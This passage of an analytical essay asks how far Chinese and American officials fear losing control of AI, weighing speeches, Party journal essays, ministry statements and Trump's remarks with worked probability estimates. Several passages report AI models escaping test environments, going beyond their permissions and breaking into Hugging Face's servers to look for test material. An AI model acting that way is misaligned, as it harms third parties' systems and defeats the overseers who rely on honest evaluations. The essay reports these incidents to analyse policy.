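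Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted the limits on chip sales to China to cover chipmaking equipment. He wrote that such measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). According to a Reuters report that Chen cites, he thought democracies should slow down only as far as they could while keeping their companies' lead over China.

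Under this plan, American companies would hold back a little, and chip controls would hold China back much more. That is close to the bottom row of the table, where the country ahead makes the proposal and the country behind rejects it, whether or not either fears losing control of AI.

Chinese commentators made roughly this argument about American sincerity. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei was contradicting himself by admitting that pacing would need China's cooperation while trying to widen the gap. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, described a commercial motive. In Liu's account, a company whose product might decide the fate of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its political importance and its valuation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic was under growing pressure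 from cheap Chinese open-source models. (Liu did also say that people should take the long-term risks seriously.)

But a sincerely frightened American could have written the same essay. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei thought a slowdown essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. For someone who believes that, chip controls make a slowdown feasible, since a country with a longer lead can use some of it to work on safety. Amodei also committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators whether or not anyone else did. Puel calls the company's unilateral measures modest, and they are, but they deserve more weight than the rest of the plan because they bind Anthropic and not China. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks that Chinese political analysts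 look to balance sheets and polls to explain such behaviour and often miss how deeply Americans hold these convictions.

Beijing's reply was more ambiguous than the headlines suggested. The *Global Times* editorial accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development and shut it out of global governance. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reported that on 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt that governance. Guo was answering a question about an essay that called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world, so he may have meant fearmongering about China rather than about AI itself.

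Beijing may not share the fear, at least not yet. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "also feel the risks". Xu doesn't speak for the state, but officials who agreed with him would see little reason to slow down.

On the other reading, Beijing shares the fear and rejected terms that would lock in a disadvantage. The editorial gives this some support by arguing that excluding China would significantly increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development" (quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). Singer also thinks the reply probably reflected geopolitics rather than a permanent position. But a government that only wanted a seat in rule-making would make the same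 argument as the editorial.

The rejection of Amodei's plan should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether Beijing fears losing control of AI. Suppose Beijing would have rejected the plan with probability 0.9 if it had this fear and 0.98 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.92, which lowers an analyst's estimate that Beijing has the fear from 50% to 48%. Beijing also had no American offer to accept, since Amodei runs a company and the president had dismissed the idea.

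The exchange counts against one of the motives for exaggeration. If China's leaders voice fear mainly to slow the United States down, mid-September was an excellent opportunity. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had endorsed Amodei's essay, and Beijing could have applauded the slowdown while condemning the chip controls. Instead, it attacked the essay. This isn't conclusive, because Chinese applause might have led Washington to reject the idea, but a government determined to slow its rival would at least have been tempted to applaud.

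Better evidence would come from terms that only a frightened laggard would accept. Suppose a mutual slowdown froze the gap between the two countries, and this lowered the laggard's payoff by 2.5 whether or not it was frightened. A frightened laggard would still gain 0.5, while an unfrightened one would lose 0.5, so accepting the deal would be evidence of fear. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If they are right, second place lowers China's payoff by more than 3 on this scale, and even a frightened Beijing would refuse.

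Evidence may come sooner from Chinese laboratories. Singer thinks Beijing's position may well change as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If a Chinese model did something like what OpenAI's agents did and Beijing's policy stayed the same, it would be much harder to argue that the terms were the only problem in September.

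## Whose beliefs count as the government's

"China believes" and "the United States believes" are shorthand. A government is many people in competing offices, some of whom may be badly frightened of AI while others have hardly thought about it. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone asking how seriously China takes artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) to first decide who they mean by China. Qian's example is a wiki called "Way to AGI", whose community claims eight million members. Only two of its hundreds of documents discuss AGI as a concept, while many explain how to make money from chatbots, so a foreign analyst who took the wiki's name as a sign of national ambition would be wrong.

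### Three things the phrase can mean

"The government believes" can mean that the top leader believes it. This meaning is the one that matters for a large bargain, because nobody below Xi or Trump could commit their country to slowing down. Experts from Tsinghua and Brookings had met 14 times since October 2019, but official talks about AI required an agreement between the two presidents, which they reached in Beijing in May 2026, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States*.

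Saying that a government believes AI could escape human control can also mean that the person with authority at the moment of decision believes it. If an AI system starts copying itself out of a data centre, the engineer on duty makes the first decision and an executive makes the next. The president's fears matter only if someone alerts the president in time, or if those fears have already shaped the engineer's instructions.

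Those instructions are the third possibility, a belief built into standing procedures. If the rules tell an operator to cut the power whenever a model reaches a forbidden network, the operator will act as a frightened person would, even if nobody on the shift is frightened. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, made this kind of explanation famous. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their missile sites in the pattern they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise them from the air. The crews were probably following the manual, but anyone who thought of the Soviet state as a single mind might have concluded that Khrushchev wanted the Americans to see the missiles.

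A procedure that now applies to AI may also have been created because of fears about something else. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe how the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, came to require companies to register their algorithms. Officials worried at the time that recommendation feeds would crowd out officially approved news. The CAC later adapted the register for generative AI. The requirement to register chatbots therefore grew out of a fear of losing control of information, and it is little evidence of whether anyone fears losing control of AI.

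### The institutions and their motives

Officials tend to stress the dangers that their own office has the powers to fight. The motives below are inferences from each body's job.

| Chinese body | Power over AI development | Likely motive for stressing particular risks |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo Standing Committee, led by Xi | Sets the line for every other body and can start or stop any programme | Wants Party control, growth and parity with the United States together, so has reason to voice both danger and promise |
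| CAC | Writes rules for public AI services and decides which may open | Put content control first; each new danger also widens its remit |
| Science ministry | Steers research plans and funds | Gains from risks that call for more research |
| Industry ministry | Runs industrial policy and standards | Prefers risks that testing can manage without slowing companies |
| Planning agency | Steers investment and the spread of AI through the economy | Worries most about falling behind |
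| Foreign ministry | Negotiates abroad; has no power over laboratories | Gains from shared dangers that earn China a say in the rules |
| Ministry of State Security | Hunts spies and leaks; can warn people off foreign tools | Looks for foreign enemies |
| Military | Builds and buys its own systems | Wants commanders in charge and the enemy behind |
| Advising scientists | Brief officials; decide nothing | Mix real alarm with an interest in funds and standing |

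The American list has fewer bodies that can give orders to a laboratory and more that can obstruct one another.

| American body | Power over AI development | Likely motive for stressing particular risks |
|---|---|---|
| President | Issues executive orders and makes deals with China | Answers to voters and markets, and wants to stay ahead |
| Treasury | Conducts economic diplomacy and restricts some investment in Chinese AI | Attends to financial risk and the terms of a bargain |
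| Commerce Department | Controls exports of chips and, as Anthropic found in June 2026, access to models | Favours risks that involve foreigners getting hold of something |
| Pentagon | Buys and uses military AI | Fears losing its advantage, and unreliable weapons |
| Intelligence agencies | Report on foreign AI; give companies few orders | Stress theft and foreign capabilities |
| Congress | Passes laws and budgets; the Senate approves treaties | Follows constituents, who may care more about jobs and children |
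| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing centre inside Commerce | Tests frontier models but cannot license them | Favours dangers that a test can measure |

Loss of control fits poorly in both tables because it involves no foreign enemy and no smuggled goods. Few offices gain much by naming it, and some that do are talking about something else. In March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said military AI should stay under human direction to avoid a runaway technology. Tencent News' *Military Applications of AI Should Be Human-Led and Avoid Loss of Control* shows that Jiang was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand that American companies let it use their AI without restrictions. Jiang could criticise a rival's armed forces in those terms without believing that AI might escape human control.

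Hu Naying works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research institute. Hu reported in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *AI Boundary-Crossing Warning* (2026) that CAICT had repeated some of the worrying tests, and that some frontier models went beyond their permissions and attacked real systems under particular test conditions. Hu also wrote that the recent incidents did not prove AI was generally out of control, though safeguards were falling behind capabilities. This restraint makes the warning more persuasive, because an institute that tests models has a strong incentive to exaggerate such results. The warning is decent evidence that some technical officials take the problem seriously, but much weaker evidence of what Xi believes.

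The most powerful ministry also changes. In Singer and Sheehan's account, the science ministry led AI policy from 2017 to early 2020 and the CAC dominated until late 2022. The CAC then shared the lead with the planning agency, as the economy weakened and ChatGPT showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. They describe the competition between Chinese bureaucracies as fierce. Someone who always treated the leading agency's views as China's would have formed three different pictures of the government in eight years, all under the same leader.

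### Chen Yixin's essay

The essay that Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, published on 13 September 2026 is a good test case, because a Straits Times column soon presented it as a glimpse of the whole country's biggest fears. According to the column, Catherine Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the essay's top concern was social stability, its second was cyberthreats that make it easier to harvest sensitive data, and it did not mention human extinction.

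JRJ's *China's Minister of State Security: AI Development Brings Six Major Risks and Challenges* (2026) reprints the list of dangers. In Chen's order they are:

1. Political security. Hostile forces can mass-produce rumours and deepfakes, in a country where more than 500 million people use AI products.
2. Cyberattack. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking a new stage in which some countries and organisations can already find software flaws quickly and in bulk.
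3. Espionage and leaks, including by Chinese users who paste sensitive material into foreign AI tools.
4. Technological monopoly, meaning export controls and other barriers that hold some countries back.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms may amplify prejudice, automated decisions blur who is responsible, and the law lags behind.
6. Warfare, with the fighting between the United States, Israel and Iran as the example.

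Thorbecke is right that extinction is not on this list, and neither is loss of control. But "social stability first" is a loose paraphrase, because Chen put political security first, which in Party usage means above all the security of the Party's own rule, and social governance fifth. The data-harvesting belongs to the third danger, not the second. Chen came closest to discussing AI acting on its own in the fifth item, which mentions automated decisions, and in a remark under the third about agent tools whose permissions outsiders can hijack, though that is misuse rather than loss of control.

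Twelve days earlier a CAC official had given a rather different list. Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the regulator's cybersecurity bureau, named five dangers at a press conference, according to Jiemian's *Cyberspace Administration: AI Currently Faces Five Kinds of Security Risk* (2026). Wang and Chen both put the growing hacking skill of frontier models second. Chen's concern was what other states and groups can do with such models. Wang made a similar point, but also warned on the regulator's behalf of "extreme loss of control", because agents had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems.

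Chen almost certainly knew about the problem. The essay appeared in the CAC's own magazine, and on 5 August the state security ministry's WeChat account had warned of an American model that escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. In that post, reprinted as *Beware of AI "Acting on Its Own"!* (Li, 2026), the ministry said the consequences would be unthinkable if such behaviour spread to government, finance or energy. It then blamed the opacity of closed models and advised people to keep secrets and personal data out of AI tools, especially foreign ones. So the ministry did mention loss of control, but it recast the danger as one of leaking secrets and personal data, which it already knew how to fight.

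The omission in September looks mostly like habit. China Leadership Monitor describes the ministry as an intelligence and counter-intelligence service since 1983, with "political security" increasingly prominent under Xi, and Chen's writing reflects that focus. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that a year earlier, in the same magazine, he had called foreign suppression of China's cyber industry the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity. In April 2026 Chen published another list of six threats, this time to China in general. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists them as subversion, coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. All six involve a human adversary, whereas a runaway AI system could be a threat without one.

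Suppose Chen would have left loss of control off the list 80% of the time if he privately feared it, and 95% of the time if he did not. These numbers are invented, but they seem about right for a spy chief. The likelihood ratio is 0.84, so an analyst who began with a 50% probability that Chen feared loss of control would drop to 46%. The estimate for Xi should move even less, because Xi can rely on other ministries to worry about AI that nobody is directing.

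The rest of the essay supports the same conclusion. It opens with Xi's statements on AI, which Chen sorted under eight headings. In the translation Cowhig (2026) published as *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, one heading makes innovation the main driving force and security the baseline. The remedies listed in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) include a supervision platform that would monitor AI and give early warnings. A well-built platform might catch an AI system acting on its own, whether or not Chen had that in mind.

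### Scientists who have access to leaders

Foreign analysts can meet Chinese scientists far more easily than members of the Politburo, so they are tempted to treat the scientists' views as evidence of what the Politburo believes. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua, helped found a series of international safety meetings in 2023. Even these meetings do not always focus on loss of control. The one in London in April 2026 concentrated on attackers who use AI, according to *Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

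An adviser's sincere fear is only limited evidence that the leader is afraid. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the adviser is afraid if the leader is, and a 60% chance if the leader is not, since many scientists worry without being encouraged to by their leaders. Even certainty about the adviser's fear would give a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, enough to raise an analyst's estimate that the leader is afraid from 50% to 60%. More interviews with the same adviser could not raise it further. Evidence about the connection between the two would help, such as whether the leader chose this adviser, asked for advice on this subject and then did something the adviser had recommended.

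Singer and Sheehan traced such a connection in China's rules for generative AI by comparing texts in date order. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments. The final version, issued that July, reflected many of their suggestions. The evidence of their influence is fairly convincing because they published their wording after the draft and before the final text.

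But other pressures also contributed. Baidu and other companies were quietly lobbying for similar changes, and youth unemployment had reached 21.3% in June, so officials had strong economic reasons to regulate a promising industry lightly. The scholars were also asking for looser rules. The episode shows that experts' wording can end up in Chinese policy, but a scientist who wants Beijing to hold back its own companies would be opposing the interests that helped the scholars in 2023.

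State media and lower-ranking officials also repeat the leader's wording. Two days after Xi's Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026, the state news agency Xinhua published a commentary built around his line about human control, *Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Control* (2026). On 1 December the head of a provincial academy quoted the same line in the *People's Daily* and listed the loss of control of AI systems among the risks (Zhang Hongshi, *Accelerate the Building of a Safe and Controllable AI Development System*, 2026). Treating the speech and the two articles as three separate signs of official fear would count Xi's statement three times. Wording that appears in expert papers before the leader uses it is much better evidence that the leadership is listening to experts.

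### Who takes the decision

Before weighing anyone's statements, an analyst has to identify which decision the belief is supposed to affect and who can make or block that decision.

- **Signing a mutual slowdown.** In China this would be for Xi and the Standing Committee. An American president could sign, but a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and without a treaty the next president could usually withdraw.
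- **Taking a dangerous model off the market.** The CAC can do this to a public service in China. American officials have a patchier set of powers, and the company may take them to court.
- **Shutting down a system that is already misbehaving.** In both countries the company's staff would probably have to act first, so their instructions matter more than any minister's speech.

Chen's essay bears weakly on all three. Wang's list bears on the second, since the regulator that Wang works for would have to act.

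The two systems also differ in what outsiders can observe. In China the top leader's belief counts for more and is harder to discern. Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he called for self-reliance and practical applications, but such reports do not show which members were alarmed or what they asked. Public agreement among Chinese officials is therefore poor evidence that they agree in private.

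American officials disagree publicly, so Chinese analysts have the opposite problem. They can find a senator, a general or a cabinet secretary to support nearly any theory of what Washington thinks, but the person they quote may have no say in policy. Even a correct reading can become outdated after an election. If Chinese intelligence established that Trump sincerely feared losing control of AI, that would be useful for a deal lasting until January 2029. For a ten-year deal, Beijing would need to know whether both parties shared the fear and whether it had shaped the laws and testing routines that a new president inherits.

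Xi faces no such deadline, so a belief he sincerely holds could guide Chinese policy for longer. But he could also change his mind without any public sign, and China has few independent institutions that could hold the policy in place for a foreign government that had relied on it.

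## Speeches, party journals and plans

Foreign analysts who want to know what China's leaders think about AI rely heavily on what the Party publishes. It publishes a great deal, much of it deliberately repetitive, so experienced readers look for places where it departs from what it usually says.

### How analysts grade an official text

The first step is to establish how authoritative a statement is. Michael Swaine, an American specialist who spent years comparing Chinese statements on foreign policy, sorted them into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. A speech by Xi or a foreign ministry statement is authoritative. Quasi-authoritative statements include newspaper commentaries under pen names that regular readers know belong to an institution, such as Zhong Sheng in the *People's Daily*. A professor's column is non-authoritative, even if the professor advises ministers.

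Analysts then adjust the grade by asking four more questions:

- Who are the intended readers? People who draft a speech for foreign guests have more reason to please their audience than people who draft an instruction to provincial officials.
- Has the wording changed? Party drafters reuse approved phrases for years, so a new phrase, or the absence of an old one, often means that somebody made a decision.
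- Do lower officials repeat it? If they do, they probably regard the line as binding, and the examples they add show what they take it to mean.
- Does the remedy suit the danger? Someone who really thinks a dam may burst will talk about moving people out of the valley.

Even a text that does well on every criterion may show only that the leadership wants officials to treat a concern as real. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also warns against tracing all Chinese policy to Xi's "delphic pronouncements", because scholars and scientists supply many of the ideas and companies have their own aims.

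### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. No Chinese text on AI could rank higher than his speech. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford's DigiChina, treats his decision to speak in person as a further sign of how much the government cares about AI. But the audience was largely foreign, and DigiChina describes the conference as a crucial place for Beijing to pitch its own model of global AI development.

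In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), risk was the second of Xi's four points, after openness and innovation. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control". In the next sentence he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Chinese officials usually describe American chip controls. Near the end of the Chinese text, he said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control (*shikong*).

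By July 2026, Chinese officials had been using the phrase about human control for years. It appeared in the ethical norms that a science ministry committee issued in September 2021 and in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi launched in October 2023. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response appeared together in the report of the Politburo's April 2025 study session. These phrases are therefore weak evidence of what Xi thought in July 2026. The sentence about *shikong* seems newer at his level and deserves the most attention from analysts.

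An English reader could easily have missed the *shikong* sentence. Less than an hour after releasing the Chinese text, the state news agency published a short English digest, Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), which kept the old phrase about human control but left out the *shikong* sentence, probably because the digest covered only the four points and the sentence came after them.

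Foreign journalists led with topics other than loss of control. In *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, Ma (2026) took the headline from Xi's point about poorer countries and interpreted his appearance as part of a geopolitical strategy. The headline was a sensible choice because Xi's new promises all concerned those countries. He offered 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for AI applications, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, but made no specific pledge to address loss of control.

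Lower officials dutifully repeated the speech, but the dangers they described were mild. Xinhua's commentary two days later quoted both of Xi's lines about control, but its reporters listed the dangers as biased algorithms, information cocoons (feeds that show people only what they already like) and the abuse of personal data. They added that making AI safe and controllable did not mean shackling it.

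On state television, Huo Fupeng, a planning-agency official, called Xi's proposals "far-sighted" and said that governance had to speed up. The scholar Xue Lan talked about the concerns of developing countries, including their languages and cultures, according to a Fudan University transcript. They would probably have chosen different examples if they had understood Xi to be warning that AI could escape human control.

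### The website's commentary on a break-in

A week after the speech, the website of *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published a much blunter text, Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?* (2026). In it, Zhong tells Chinese readers how two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI had been testing how well the two could find and exploit security flaws, with loosened safeguards but no direct internet access. The models reached the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and got into its servers. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who runs out of the exam hall and searches the teachers' office for the answers.

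Zhong then asks whether AI could escape control, and gives both sides. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with those who are worried, writing that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk and no longer as science fiction.

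But Zhong firmly rejects the idea of refusing to develop AI, and blames American policy for the break-in, because it relies on the market and pays little attention to safety. (Europe gets a scolding too, for regulating so strictly that it hampers innovation.)

When Chinese commentary on AI risk blames an American company, that blame is a reason to discount it. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) observed in September that the two countries each see the other as the problem. An article about a reckless American company would be useful to Beijing even if nobody there feared losing control of AI.

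Still, Zhong describes a general mechanism rather than just accusing OpenAI of carelessness. In this account, a capable system with one goal and enough tools can assemble thousands of small steps into a path that its designers never imagined. Nothing in it is specific to American models. Zhong's remedies also suit the danger fairly well, since they call for developers to set clear limits on what an agent may decide and keep records that let people trace what it did. In August, by contrast, the state security ministry responded to the same break-in by advising people to keep their secrets out of foreign chatbots.

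### The *Qiushi* essay of November

On 16 November 2026 the printed journal took up the subject. Print ranks above the website, and the readers are mainly Party officials. Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, sees four challenges:

1. AI keeps changing, so regulators are always aiming at a moving target.
2. Its risks spread across borders.
3. Poor countries are falling further behind.
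4. Societies disagree about ethics.

The passage that caught foreigners' attention is in the second challenge. Qing Yuan lists deepfakes and biased algorithms, then criminals who use AI to attack water and power systems, then autonomous weapons and algorithmic misjudgement in war, and lastly escape from human control. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models "already show signs of breaking free of human constraints". During an intelligence explosion, the passage continues, AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect, and there might even be dangers "that threaten human survival".

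Qing Yuan introduces the last passage in the list with "even more alarming" in the Chinese text, so the list seems to build up to it rather than rank it as a low priority. Within the passage, Qing Yuan states the signs of escape as a present fact but the threat to survival only as a possibility.

The wording also changed. Xi had not mentioned human survival in July, and Zhong had mentioned it only as Musk's opinion. Qing Yuan states the warning in the journal without attributing it to anyone.

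Qing Yuan's remedies barely address runaway AI. They include better tools for finding risks and software flaws, flexible rules that leave industry room to experiment, and help for poorer countries. The most relevant is a call for safety red lines that nobody may cross, but Qing Yuan does not say where the lines are. The essay proposes no limit on training, no test that a model must pass, and no plan for shutting one down. It suggests starting international cooperation in fields of low sensitivity, such as climate warnings, public-health monitoring and disaster rescue, but nobody who feared for human survival would expect work in those fields to remove the danger.

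Qing Yuan argues that rival camps distrust one another, that full agreement is out of reach for now, and that small practical projects could build trust. A frightened government might well reason like that if it thought Washington would refuse anything bigger. So might a government that only wanted to look cooperative while complaining about export controls, and Qing Yuan does complain about them.

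According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. His claim is about the language and the journal, so it could be true even if Xi hasn't changed his mind. jacquesthibs also reports more cautious readings, in which the essay reflects the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy, and notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable, which fits the more cautious readings.

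The essay was probably not written for Washington, or at least not mainly, even though it came out three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Qiushi* regularly comes out on the 1st and 16th of the month, and an author addressing Americans would be unlikely to put the message in the middle of a paragraph in Chinese.

Eleven days later the journal's website ran a digest that repeated the survival passage word for word, and a companion piece setting out the remedies. Both credit the two people who edited Zhong's commentary in July. The repetition comes from one institution, so it doesn't show that ministries or provinces have adopted the position. But if a senior official had objected to the passage, the website would probably have left it out.

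Some invented numbers show how the essay's passage can be evidence that the leadership fears losing control of AI while its mild remedies are evidence against it. Suppose *Qiushi* would print such a passage with probability 0.3 if the leadership had this fear and 0.12 if it did not, a ratio of 2.5. Suppose also that, given such a passage, the remedies would be this mild with probability 0.6 if the leadership was afraid and 0.8 if it was not, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying the ratios gives about 1.9, which moves an analyst's estimate that the leadership is afraid from 50% to 65%. Xi's own speech would justify a smaller change, even though he far outranks Qing Yuan, because he would have used his safest phrases whether or not he was afraid.

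### Four terms that translate badly

An English-speaking analyst who grades these texts is often grading a translation.

*Shikong* literally means "lose control" and doesn't specify who loses control of what. Xi used it without defining it. Zhong applies it to the Hugging Face break-in, although that incident would meet the stricter definition only if people had also been unable to correct or stop the models. Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* essay never uses the word. Its most alarming sentence is about breaking free of *constraints*, so an analyst who counted mentions of *shikong* in Party journals would miss the essay.

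*Anquan* can mean safety, as in a safe bridge, or security, as in national security. Xi used it throughout his speech, and the official translators had to choose each time:

| What Xi said | Closer translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| *anquan kekong* | *anquan* and controllable | "secure and controllable" |
| *anquan, kekao, kekong* | *anquan*, reliable and controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" |
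| *fazhan he anquan bingzhong* | equal weight on development and *anquan* | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| *guojia anquan* | national *anquan* | "national security" |

The third row matters most. In Chinese, Xi balanced *anquan* against development. The English version mentions development only as the area in which he emphasized safety, so an American reader would think China more cautious than a Chinese reader would. The translators may have only wanted a smoother sentence. Chinese officials can also use *anquan* to discuss both faulty machines and hostile foreigners, so an American who always translates it as "safety" will find agreement that isn't there.

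*Zhineng baofa* is Qing Yuan's term for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. *Baofa* is an ordinary word for an eruption or outbreak, and according to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". On that reading, Qing Yuan may mean little more than the rapid progress that is already visible.

The context favours the stronger reading. Qing Yuan writes earlier in the essay that advanced agents already show signs of continuing to evolve by themselves, and the sentence in question is about their goals drifting. Chinese developers discuss such self-improvement openly, and one, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

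The phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* may cause the most confusion. English writers usually translate it as AGI, but *tongyong* is the everyday word for "general-purpose", so the phrase can also mean AI that does many jobs instead of one. Both senses appear in writing connected with *Qiushi*. Qing Yuan calls AI a *tongyong* disruptive technology, meaning that it has many uses. But the phrase must mean AGI when Zhong reports Musk's fear that *tongyong rengong zhineng* might slip out of human control.

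The phrase appears in China's current Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). A Five-Year Plan is excellent evidence by rank and audience, because ministries and provinces base their own plans on it and its main readers are Chinese officials. The 2021–2025 plan did not use the phrase, so its inclusion also meets the test of departure from earlier language.

The translation affects a large American debate over whether China is "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) recalls that several experts long insisted it wasn't. An analyst who translates the plan's term as "AGI" has evidence against those experts, but one who translates it as "general-purpose AI" sees an industrial policy for versatile software, which is roughly what the experts would have predicted.

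Even on the stronger reading, the plan is evidence of ambition. Leaders who think AGI is possible are more likely to fear losing control of it than leaders who think it is a fantasy, but many people expect AGI without having that fear. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are beginning to believe in AGI but not in artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Officials who share that outlook might expect AI to be a powerful new workforce and see no special reason why its managers would lose control of it.

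### Reading Trump from Beijing

A Chinese analyst can ask the same questions about Trump's remarks. Trump's rank is as high as Xi's, but many people worked on Xi's speech before he read it out, while Trump made most of his remarks in answer to reporters. Trump's remarks are therefore better evidence than Xi's speech of what the speaker was thinking that day, but worse evidence of what his government had decided.

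On a trip to Ireland in mid-September 2026, Trump said that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). He allowed that guardrails were possible, then added that "whoever wins with AI wins". At the United Nations on 22 September, he announced that American documents would call AI "super intelligence" and promised to encourage the technology (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026).

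Trump made the hoax remark on 26 September, two days after he received Xi. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he refused to slow down and compared fears about AI with global warming and the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia, both of which he calls hoaxes. He said that the critics wanted to "stop our progress" and that he would rather not "integrate" with China, because a country that is leading doesn't open up its work.

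Trump's remarks suggest that he does not believe AI could escape human control, and that inference may well be right. But he was attacking people who want to slow AI development, and he put their warnings in a category he reserves for his political opponents. He would have had electoral reasons to talk this way even if he privately worried about AI escaping control.

On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi again, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that superintelligence "may be too super". This looks like a conversion compared with September, but his wording changes often, so the change is weaker evidence than it would normally be. He had already mentioned guardrails in Ireland, so the new element was "joint". That is a change from his September refusal to integrate, and it is stronger evidence about his willingness to work with China than about whether he thinks AI could escape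 human control.

Beijing has its own problem in translating Trump's use of "superintelligence". Specialists use the word for AI far beyond human ability, but since September Trump has used it for AI in general. He may have meant that the machines could become too powerful to control, or he may have been joking about his own brand name. A translator who wrote *chaoji zhineng*, the standard Chinese term for superintelligence, would choose the alarming reading without noticing the other. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the new name and "attaches importance" to it, a response that did not commit the ministry to any view of what the name means.

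Suppose Trump would be half as likely to make the hoax remark if he feared losing control of AI as if he didn't, and twice as likely to make the "too super" remark. The likelihood ratios, 0.5 and 2, multiply to 1, so a Chinese analyst who started out 50% confident that Trump has this fear would remain at 50%. This calculation assumes that the two remarks are separate pieces of evidence about one stable belief. If Trump tends to reflect the last conversation he had, they are mostly evidence about whom he had been talking to.

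Trump's priorities are easier to read. In Ireland and at the White House, he insisted on keeping the American lead in AI, and in November his treasury secretary was still saying the same about the laboratories' lead. Beijing can be fairly confident that any guardrails Trump has in mind would have to leave that lead intact.

To find out whether the November remark meant more than that, a Chinese analyst would do best to check whether it led to orders to officials. Trump ordered the new name used in official communications within days of deciding to announce it. An instruction to the Commerce Department's testing centre to check whether models can escape their operators would show that he, or someone with access to him, took the worry as seriously as the name.

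## Summit declarations and diplomatic statements

A summit declaration needs the consent of everyone who signs it, unlike Xi's speech in Shanghai or Trump's remarks. The host government usually circulates a draft some weeks ahead, the other delegations propose deletions and softer verbs, and disputed phrases stay in square brackets until someone concedes. If the host wants every signature, every delegation has a veto, and the wording ends up about as weak as the least willing government requires.

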